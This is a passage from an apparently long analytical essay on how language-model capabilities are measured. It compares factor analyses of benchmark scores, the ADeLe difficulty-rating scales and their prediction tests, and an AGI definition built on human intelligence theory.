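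But the evidence for exactly three factors was weak. One common measure of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A different statistical method gave much the same three groups, but the reasoning factor depended heavily on two closely related models, InstructGPT davinci-002 and davinci-003, which account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the published reasoning scores. Without them, the reasoning factor might have largely disappeared.

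Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between the models' scores on 12 tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking varied tests of mental ability. A single general factor explained 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people's scores.

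They had expected four narrower abilities under the general one: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. That structure failed because the calculation produced negative variances, which are impossible. A structure with the general factor and one combined factor for reading and knowledge fitted the data acceptably, but only after they had adjusted it to the same data.

Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and professional subjects, so some of the agreement may come from their shared format. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity between tests may have inflated the general factor. They add that even the verbal parts of human intelligence tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Very long tests also raise the correlations, because they contain less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was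 0.63.

### Eight factors from 44 benchmarks

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. It gives the factors names such as general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge, and graduate-level reasoning.

Some of the factors group benchmarks in ways that the benchmarks' own descriptions don't suggest. GPQA and TriviaQA both ask factual questions, but GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, loads most heavily on the reasoning factor, and TriviaQA loads substantially on the factor for reading documents. Using the factors, Maimon and colleagues could also estimate a new model's scores on all 44 benchmarks fairly accurately from 12 of them.

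Removing any one benchmark barely changed the eight factors, and removing 30% of the models at random rotated them by less than 14 degrees. Extracting six or seven factors instead of eight rotated them much more, by 43 to 60 degrees.

The eight factors would not make equally good axes on a chart. The factor for social and ethical judgement has its highest loading, 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, so it explains only about 14% of the variance in models' scores even on that test. Its axis would look as reliable as the one for general language understanding, a factor on which nine benchmarks have loadings of 0.78 or more.

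Marking methods may also partly explain why general language understanding and document reading appear as separate factors. Most of the leading benchmarks for general language understanding ask the model to choose a category, while most of those for document reading ask it to write an answer. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the written answers, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks marked by a language model agree especially closely.

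Analysing individual questions does not remove this problem. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reports three factors, which it names quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. The most prominent questions on these factors came from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively. Those benchmarks differ in format and style as well as in subject, so the analysis cannot show which difference created the factors.

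Naming the capabilities requires interpretation. Burnell and colleagues call this step somewhat subjective, and Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose names from summaries of the leading benchmarks. The labels therefore still depend on a reading of the tests, although they now have to fit a pattern in the scores.

Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the benchmark scores. This result gives no reason to prefer the factors for predicting votes. The profile could still be useful, since voters may favor fluent answers over precise ones.

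### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines dozens of benchmarks. The largest component explained about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to very different benchmarks, including science questions and software repair. The second component was borderline significant under parallel analysis.

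Epoch AI named that borderline component "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it tended to do well at tasks such as operating a computer, and badly at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

This component probably reflects what Anthropic was trying to build at the time. If another company had worked hard on both computer use and video, scores on the two might have risen together and the component might have disappeared. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in the table using scores from the five most similar models, which adds some doubt about a component that was already borderline.

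Epoch AI uses the result to discuss two explanations of general capability. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

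Psychologists have had the same argument about people for a century. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes a general factor that is a statistical summary from one that is a real cause inside the mind. Test scores can correlate without any single cause if each test draws on many small processes and shares some of them with other tests. Overlapping training data could have this effect on language models' scores, and so could the tendency of newer models to be better at everything.

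### Correcting for size

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. A curve based only on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

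He then predicted each subtask score from the model's size and subtracted the prediction. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the correlation, but models that score above their prediction on one subtask still tend to do so on the others.

Kearns's proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two stages:

capability = weight × log(size) + the model's own deviation

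transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

Size affects the capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. The transformation corrects for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near 0% and 100%. With this method, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns interprets them as the abilities to do simple counting and parsing, to reason with some feel for meaning, and to keep track of many steps.

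He concludes from including size that the single dominant factor was an illusion. But when he transformed the scores and left size out, the shares were already 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little.

To test whether the capabilities generalise, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing subtask to learn how scores on it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. His method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks.

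That advantage over principal components could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one subtask. The missing subtasks also came from BIG-Bench Hard and had the same multiple-choice format as the others. Predicting scores on a different kind of benchmark, such as one with written answers, would be a harder and more useful test.

Whether to correct scores for model size depends on how they will be used. If larger models are better at mathematics because they are larger, subtracting the effect of size removes real differences in mathematical ability from the scores. Corrected scores help a researcher find out which abilities go together among models of equal size, but someone choosing a model to do their accounts would want the uncorrected scores.

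### A structural test and a predictive test

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied more recent models and fixed four hypotheses before analysing the data. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, but the main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Four of the benchmarks represent paid or practical work, such as professional tasks, banking procedures and work at a command line. Zhu calls these the economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure anything the others do not.

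Parallel analysis kept one factor. The largest component accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, far above the 1.79 that random tables would produce. The next accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. A single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the largest was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

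Because developers often keep the size of their best models secret, Zhu corrected for release date instead. Release date explained about half the differences between models on the largest factor, and removing its effect lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. That fall of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 points Zhu had specified in advance. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the margin of error ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

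The economic benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had chosen. When Zhu extracted three factors, they loaded most heavily on the same one, but so did a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers. This is at most weak evidence for a separate economic factor.

Zhu then tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors lowered the squared error by 0.037 of the benchmark's variance (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

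The two tests can disagree because a factor can be too small to keep and still help with prediction. In the table of four models, Kaiser's rule discards the contrast between subjects. But someone who predicted law scores from the average of the other three subjects would expect P to beat Q, when Q is 30 points ahead.

The improvement depends on the prediction method. Zhu's main result comes from a linear method, which predicts from a weighted sum of the factors. Methods based on decision trees, which group the models through a series of yes-or-no questions, had errors 0.18 and 0.23 higher with three factors than with the average, several times the linear method's gain. The linear result is stronger evidence because the tree methods were less accurate with both the factors and the average, and 96 configurations give them little to learn from. Still, the case for several factors would be more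 convincing if the improvement held across methods.

The result also isn't specific to economic benchmarks. Three factors improved the linear predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Leaving out all four would better test whether they measure something that academic tests miss. For now, Zhu's results support reporting the benchmarks separately, but not drawing a separate axis called "economic capability".

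### The answer depends on which models are included

Studies differ widely in how many factors they find and in the largest factor's share of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across 156 models. The shares below are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of all variance and others of common variance only.

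| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Factors kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of all variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of all variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Not reported |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of all variance |
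| Kearns, before correcting for size | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of common variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 74.5% of common variance, with 3 extracted |

The tests and the rules for keeping factors explain some of this variation, but the choice of models matters too. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which reduced the set from 96 to 89, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, even though the remaining scores were unchanged.

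Across the four models in the table, algebra and history scores have a correlation of 0.62. If the analyst drops the weak models R and S, the correlation becomes −1, because P is better at algebra and Q is better at history. A study that includes both small old models and large new ones will tend to find a strong general factor, while a study of the current leaders may find trade-offs.

Krakauer's results fit this pattern. On four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variance in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Because the later group is so small, this is only weak evidence that models have specialised.

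A model's factor scores can change when other models join the analysis, because a score of 0 usually means average for the models in the table. If ten stronger models are added, a model that scored 0 may fall to −1 without getting any worse. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the old factors fixed and scoring new models on them. However, when Maimon and colleagues did so, the error in reconstructing benchmark scores was 0.10 for the older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. They consider the factors largely stable, but an error three or four times as large suggests that a profile based on old factors can miss a good deal about a new model.

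### An ability with no differences cannot become a factor

Factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. Suppose the four models also take a spelling test, which they all find easy, and a lip-reading test, which none of them can do:

| Model | Algebra | Spelling | Lip-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 65 | 100 | 0 |
| R | 45 | 100 | 0 |
| S | 35 | 100 | 0 |

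To calculate a correlation, the analyst divides by the standard deviation of each column, which measures its spread. The standard deviation is zero for spelling and lip-reading, so their correlations with other columns are undefined and the analyst has to drop both. The resulting profile would have no axis for anything that every model does perfectly or fails at completely.

A new model can bring a missing ability into the analysis, but how that ability appears to relate to the others may then depend on that model alone. Suppose a fifth model scores 60 on lip-reading. If it also scores 95 on algebra, the two tests correlate at 0.56 and might appear to share a factor. If it scores 35 on algebra, they correlate at −0.44.

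As models improve, the leading ones can all score close to the maximum on a benchmark. Krakauer notes that the benchmark then has too little variance to be useful in factor analysis. An axis can therefore disappear from a profile because every model has mastered the skill.

Factor analysis is meant to explain differences between models, and someone choosing between these four has no need to compare them on spelling. But anyone who wants to know what P can do would want to know that it can spell and can't lip-read. The analyst could restore the missing variance in spelling by adding much weaker models. Those models would also be worse at everything else, though, which would strengthen the general factor and make other distinctions harder to see.

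### Uneven models under one dominant factor

A model can be better at some subjects than others even when one factor explains most of the variance across models. In the table of four models, general strength explains 76% of the variance, yet model P scores 95 on algebra and 65 on law.

Scores on two tests can be perfectly correlated across models even when every model does much worse on one of them. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 on coding, and 30, 20 and 10 on reading diagrams, the correlation is exactly 1 and one factor explains all the variation between models. Yet each model scores 60 points lower on diagrams. Correlations ignore the average difficulty of each test, so they don't reveal a weakness that all the models share. On a chart of factor scores, the middle model would be average on every axis, and a reader might think it was equally good at both tasks.

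The correlations in real data also leave plenty of room for individual strengths. The average rank correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. If two benchmarks had an ordinary correlation of that size and standard deviations of 20 points each, predictions of one score from the other would typically be off by about 12 points. Some models deviate more, such as Grok 4.3 with reasoning off, which scored more than a full standard deviation above Zhu's three-factor prediction on professional tasks.

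## Can capabilities be measured on scales of task difficulty?

Factor analysis compares models with each other, so it can't reveal that all of them are bad at reading diagrams. Another approach is to rate the difficulty of each test item. A high jumper's best height in centimetres stays the same when a better jumper enters the competition. Similarly, if evaluators can rate how hard each diagram is to read, they can look for the difficulty level at which one model starts to fail, without testing any others.

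Zhou and colleagues, who used ratings of this kind to audit 20 benchmarks, also used them to measure models. In their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a language model rates how much of each of 18 capabilities every item requires, and the model under test answers the items. For each capability, the researchers then fit a curve of the model's success rate against demand level. The model's ability level is the demand level at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 18 ability levels together are its capability profile.

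### The scales

The project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, describes all 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
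| Knowledge | Everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unusual an item is); volume (how long it takes) |

A further number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Zhou and colleagues chose these scales by judgement, not from correlations. They started with a list of capabilities drawn from research on people, animals and AI, dropped those that can't be tested with text, such as hearing, and split some of the others. For example, they separated comprehension from expression because some tasks require a model to understand a text but not to write one.

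Each scale has a rubric with a general description, six levels and three example items for each level. For knowledge of natural science, the levels roughly follow the stages of education:

| Level | Knowledge required | People who could answer, as a rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
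| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

The rule of thumb in the last column is meant to make the scales comparable. If level 4 logic is about as rare among people as level 4 chemistry, a model with 4 for logic and 3 for chemistry is better at logic, which nobody could conclude from two benchmark percentages. But the researchers used the rule as a guide when writing the rubrics and did not check it by testing people on every scale. One of their examples suggests that it doesn't always hold. They say the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, may be level 4 for modelling other minds, yet most children can pass it by about the age of five. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie the levels to data about human populations.

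Zhou and colleagues also want the scales to work like metres, so that an item at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They take this to mean that the logarithm of the odds of success halves whenever the demand doubles. A model that solved 80% of items at level 1 would then solve about 67% at level 2, 59% at level 4 and 54% at level 8. Its success rate would approach 50% but never reach it, which is incompatible with the method's definition of ability as the level at which success is 50%. It is therefore safer to read the levels as steps of increasing difficulty, and not to say that a model with an ability of 4 is twice as good as one with an ability of 2.

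### Rating 16,108 items

The items come from benchmarks that researchers published in 2024 or that had a good reputation. Zhou and colleagues admitted a benchmark only if the best models of the time scored below 75% on it and a program could check the answers. They took up to 500 items from each of 63 tasks, 21,996 in all. They then removed items that GPT-4o flagged because the question seemed ambiguous or a matter of opinion, or the answer key seemed wrong, and items on which two language models disagreed about whether an answer was correct. This left 16,108 items.

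GPT-4o then rated every item on every scale, which produced 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received one rubric and one item, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, the majority decided. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they choose levels at random. Values above 0.7 usually count as good. Agreement among the authors averaged 0.83 before discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86.

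The index penalises disagreement fairly lightly. Two raters who always differed by one level would score about 0.83, even though one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people could solve the item. Some disagreements were larger. For knowledge of applied science, the human raters gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 and GPT-4o gave it a 4, perhaps because the humans counted it as natural science.

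GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so its ratings might reflect its own difficulties. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company. Its agreement with the human raters averaged 0.83, and its ratings predicted the tested models' success almost as well as GPT-4o's did. This suggests that the ratings don't depend much on which strong model produces them, though a small Llama model did noticeably worse, averaging 0.74. Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions changed GPT-4o's ratings very little, except for everyday knowledge. Language models could still all make the same mistake, such as underestimating how hard it is for them to count letters.

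### From ratings to an ability level

If an item requires level 3 knowledge of natural science and level 4 logic, a wrong answer is little evidence about the model's scientific knowledge, because weak logic could explain it. Items that require only science are too rare to rely on, so Zhou and colleagues keep an item for a scale if none of its other demands is at a higher level. This item therefore counts towards logic at level 4 but not towards science. An item at level 3 on both scales, and no higher on any other, counts towards both.

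For natural science, this leaves 3,785 items: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The researchers calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit the curve

probability of success = σ(k × (a − d))

where d is the demand level, a is the level at which success falls to 50%, k is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same logistic function that item response theory uses. Every level with at least 100 items gets the same weight, however many items it has, and smaller levels get less. The researchers also add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and give it as much weight as all the real levels together.

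For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the curve falls to 50% at a demand level of 4.3, so the model should solve about half of the science items at that difficulty, more of those at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Even with an ability of 4.3, it can fail items at level 4 or below.

The published ability is the area under the curve. When the curve starts near 100%, this area is almost equal to a, the level at which the curve falls to 50%. The two can differ for weak models. For example, a gentle curve with k = 0.5 that falls to 50% at level 1 has an area of about 1.9, so a reader who took the published ability to be the 50% level would overestimate that level by almost 1.

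### Why the ability stays at 4.3

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct averages 62% on the 3,785 science items. Repeating the 699 hardest items, those at level 5, 500 times would bring that average below 40%, because the copies would make up 99% of the test and the average would almost equal the model's success rate at level 5. The model's ability level would stay the same, because its success rate at level 5 would not change and the curve would give that level no more weight than before.

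The estimated ability stays the same in this example because the added items are exact copies. With new items, it would stay the same only if they were about as hard for the model as the old ones at the same level. This is difficult to guarantee at the top level, which includes everything from a graduate exam question to an unsolved research problem. If a benchmark maker added many unsolved problems, success at level 5 would fall, and so would the estimated ability.

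The mix of other demands also has to stay similar. Suppose a model solves 70% of level 4 science items that need little logic, and 40% of those that also need level 4 logic. If half the items need the logic, the model's success rate at level 4 is 55%, which puts its estimated ability a little above 4. If four fifths need it, the rate is 46%, which puts the estimate a little below 4. According to the supplement to the published paper, the estimates depend on how demands are correlated within the collection of items.

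Zhou and colleagues found groups of items with very similar ratings and randomly removed most of each group, which cut the collection to 6,179 items. The profiles of all 15 models they had tested stayed nearly the same. However, the remaining items came from the same 20 benchmarks, so this does not show whether items from other sources would produce similar profiles.

Llama's ability level is calculated from its own answers and no other model's, so testing another model can't change it, even if these assumptions are false. A factor score could change when another model is tested.

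### The first 15 profiles

The original 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They ranged from Babbage-002, which solved 10% of the items, to OpenAI's o1, which solved 84%. All are now old, so their profiles are mainly useful as a test of the method.

On the knowledge scales, ability depended mostly on model size. Large models did well, and small models did worse even when trained on the outputs of a much stronger model. But the last increase in size made little difference, with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama only slightly ahead of the 90-billion-parameter version on nearly every scale.

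Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They also did better at identifying relevant information and at modelling other minds, as did even a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues found the result on modelling other minds surprising and warned that it is based on few items.

A less surprising possibility is that reasoning models did well on the social items because many of those items test logic. One of the items rated highest for modelling other minds describes a celebrity who must decide whether to deny some gossip, and asks what must be true if the statement is true. The situation is social, but the question is the kind found in logic tests. Tasks in which a model has to work out what somebody wants during a conversation would be a better test, but the collection has almost none.

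By August 2026, profiles were available for 21 models. When researchers combined the 18 scales into ten groups and plotted the best ability level so far against release date, it rose in a roughly straight line for every group, with the possible exception of attention and scanning. In every group, at least one model had passed level 5. On the volume scale, each level above the lowest ones represents about ten times as much working time as the one before, so a straight line there means that task length grew exponentially. Items at level 5 would take a competent person at least 16 hours. The set contained no Claude models, so the best models may have been further ahead than the plots suggest.

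### Predicting which items a model will solve

If the ratings capture what makes an item hard, they should help predict whether a model will solve an item it has not yet attempted. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each model, they trained the program on the 18 ratings and the unguessability of some items, along with the model's results on those items. The program then estimated the model's chance of success on other items.

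These predictions are scored by AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC that Desai and colleagues used. Here it is the chance that the program ranks a solved item above a failed one. Coin tosses would score 0.5, as would predicting the benchmark average for every item, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

The researchers made the test harder in stages. In the easiest version, the new items came from tasks the program had already seen. Then they held back whole tasks, and finally whole benchmarks. The table shows averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

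| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text of the item, read by a language model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average meaning of the words in the item | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the language model did as well as the demand ratings. It lost more accuracy than they did on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned features that mattered only in the old ones. The program that used word meanings did slightly worse than chance on the new benchmarks. The demand ratings also gave more realistic probabilities. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the language model.

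The ADeLe Team's summary for a general audience reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This number seems to come from the AUROC for GPT-4o, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. AUROC is also a different measure from accuracy. A program that always predicted success would be right about 84% of the time for o1, because o1 solved 84% of the items, but the program's AUROC would be 0.5.

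The averages also obscure a difference between reasoning models and older kinds of model, which matters more now than it did in 2025. For the six reasoning models in the test, the demand ratings achieved an average AUROC of only 0.70 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.69 for the single difficulty rating and 0.68 for the language model. Most of the advantage came from older kinds of model, such as GPT-4o, for which the figures were 0.83, 0.73 and 0.74. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' results to a shortage of very hard items, which is plausible because there is little to predict when a model succeeds on nearly everything. A harder set of items is needed to test whether the 18 scales are as informative about reasoning models as they are about older ones.

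### Does the profile itself predict anything?

The random forest is trained on the ratings and the model's right and wrong answers, not on the capability profile. Good predictions are therefore evidence for the ratings, but only indirect evidence that the 18 ability levels are meaningful.

Zhou and colleagues tested the profile more directly with a formula. For each scale, the formula subtracts the item's demand from the model's ability and turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function. It then combines the probabilities for all the scales and the chance of guessing into one number. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76, well below the random forest's 0.84 and slightly above the 0.73 of a single difficulty rating.

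How the scales are combined may be part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is two levels short on the second scale, so one would expect it to fail. Its probabilities of success on the four scales are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, and their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 52%, which is still too high. The best version of the formula lies between these two averages, so strength on scales that hardly matter can hide a shortfall on the one that does.

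The predictions also don't require 18 separate scales. With five of the scales and unguessability, the random forest achieved 0.74 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the full set, so someone who only wanted predictions could do much less rating.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful scales differ between families of models. Logical reasoning was the second most useful input for the Llama models but not among the top ten for the DeepSeek models. A scale can also seem useless because current benchmarks hardly test the ability it measures, as with spatial reasoning. These are good reasons to keep the scales for explaining failures and building new tests, but they don't show that all 18 scales carry separate information about the models tested so far.

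### Abilities beyond the hardest items

Some models have abilities well above 5, but these values are extrapolations because no item has a rating above 5. For example, a curve with k = 0.5 that falls to 50% at level 9 and one with k = 0.3 that falls to 50% at level 12 differ by less than two percentage points at every level from 2 to 5. Both predict success rates of about 96% at level 2 and 89% at level 5. No realistic number of items at those levels could separate them reliably. Which curve fits better therefore depends largely on the imaginary zero at level 20, where the first curve predicts almost no success and the second predicts 8%.

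The 4.3 in the Llama example doesn't have this problem, because the model's success rate falls below 50% within the range of the items. For the strongest models, an ability above 5 is good evidence that they can handle most level 5 items, but weak evidence of how much further they could go. This also affects the trends across the 21 models, since the latest points depend most on extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second rubric that would re-rate only the items now at 5+, using levels from 5 to 10+.

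### Scales with few items

The amount of evidence varies greatly between axes. About 7,000 items count towards knowledge of applied science, compared with 343 for modelling other minds and 290 for verbal expression. At the highest level, modelling other minds has 13 items and verbal expression has one. On a radial chart, these axes look as well supported as the others.

The range of tasks is also narrow. All the items are text, and the models worked without tools, so the profiles do not measure how well models handle images, browse the web or work on projects lasting several days. The researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones because a program could not mark them reliably, which partly explains why verbal expression has so few items.

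The benchmarks are public and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have seen the items during training. If a model has memorised the answer to a level 5 question, the method still records a success at level 5. The atypicality scale is meant to help with this, but it is based on GPT-4o's judgement of how likely an item is to have appeared elsewhere, not on a record of what any model saw.

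### Uneven models and overlapping scales

The rule for selecting items can also misrepresent a model that is much better at some things than at others. A model with excellent logic but almost no knowledge of science would fail the item with level 4 logic and level 3 science because of the science. The method counts this as a failure at logic, because logic is the higher demand, and leaves the item out when estimating the model's science ability. If there are many such items, the model's logic score will be too low, and its profile will look more even than it should.

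Selecting items this way also gives some very different items equal weight. An item at level 5 for logic and no higher than level 2 on any other scale counts the same towards logic as an item at level 5 on every scale, though the second is surely harder.

One strength can also compensate for another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person, which can be done by face or by voice. Similarly, a model might answer a text item asking for 17³ by multiplying or by remembering that it is 4,913. If the rubric classes the item as multiplication, recall will be counted as quantitative reasoning. Neither the procedure nor the AND rule in the skill models that Jo and Wilson compared accounts for this.

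Some of the scales overlap heavily. The learning and abstraction scale correlates above 0.8 with two others and is also closely related to logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that two scales are distinct if someone can write an item that is high on one and low on the other, even if such items are rare. This is a reasonable test of whether the ideas differ. But when the same items count towards both scales, the two ability levels will tend to rise and fall together, and the chart will show two axes even though the evidence supports little more than one.

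### Rival methods and outside tests

Zhou and colleagues criticise factor analysis and item response theory because the results of both methods depend on which models are tested. They suspect that Burnell and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac reached different conclusions because the two studies sampled different models. The criticism fits the evidence on factor analysis, but Zhou and colleagues are proposing an alternative. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, also co-wrote the study by Burnell and colleagues. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, another co-author recommends ADeLe as a way to make AI safer and warns readers of a likely bias.

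The prediction tests don't show whether difficulty scales work better than factor scores, because they compared the scales only with other ways of describing items. A model's ability level can also be stable without being valid. If the rubric is wrong about what makes a task hard, the ability level will be wrong too, even though it stays the same whichever other models are in the study.

In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) at Thomson Reuters, Oxford and Imperial College London tested whether the ratings could help estimate a model's score on a large benchmark from a small number of items. They had GPT-4o rate the items on 16 of the scales, grouped items with similar ratings and tested models on one item from each group. Using 0.25% of the items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, they estimated full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points.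 On Humanity's Last Exam, the error was 2.9 points with 2% of the items.

These results were competitive with methods based on item response theory, which need answers from hundreds of other models. The ratings cost less than a tenth as much to prepare, and they also work for a new benchmark that no model has taken. Bean and colleagues left one strong competing method out of the comparison because it needs results from more than 5,000 models.

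This is useful outside evidence that the ratings identify items on which a model will perform similarly. It is weaker evidence for the profiles, because a method can choose representative items well even if a 4 for logic and a 4 for chemistry don't represent equal ability.

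## Can human tests or expert ratings supply the axes?

ADeLe takes its items from existing benchmarks, so it has few for abilities that benchmark makers have neglected, such as modelling other minds. Evaluators can instead start with a list of abilities and find or write tests for each. Three recent proposals do this, taking their lists from research on people or from expert judgement.

The best argument for a fixed list is that it can include abilities no current AI system has. A factor analysis has to drop any test that all the models fail, as with lip-reading in the earlier example.

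### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its axes are ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, the basis for nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of factor analysis, so the axes come from correlations between people's test scores, not those of AI systems.

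Each domain is worth 10 points, which the researchers divide among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for example, a model can earn 4 points for linking unrelated things (such as a face and a name), 3 for recalling the gist of stories and events, and 3 for recalling things word for word. An evaluator judges whether the model can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of items, and different evaluators may reach different totals.

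| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most informative result. Both models could hold a lot of text in a single session, but neither kept what it had learned for the next one.

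A total of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than Hendrycks and colleagues expect of a college graduate. They give totals for two models but for no people, so nobody knows how far below 100% an ordinary graduate would score. They acknowledge that weighting the ten scores equally is a choice, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way to average them.

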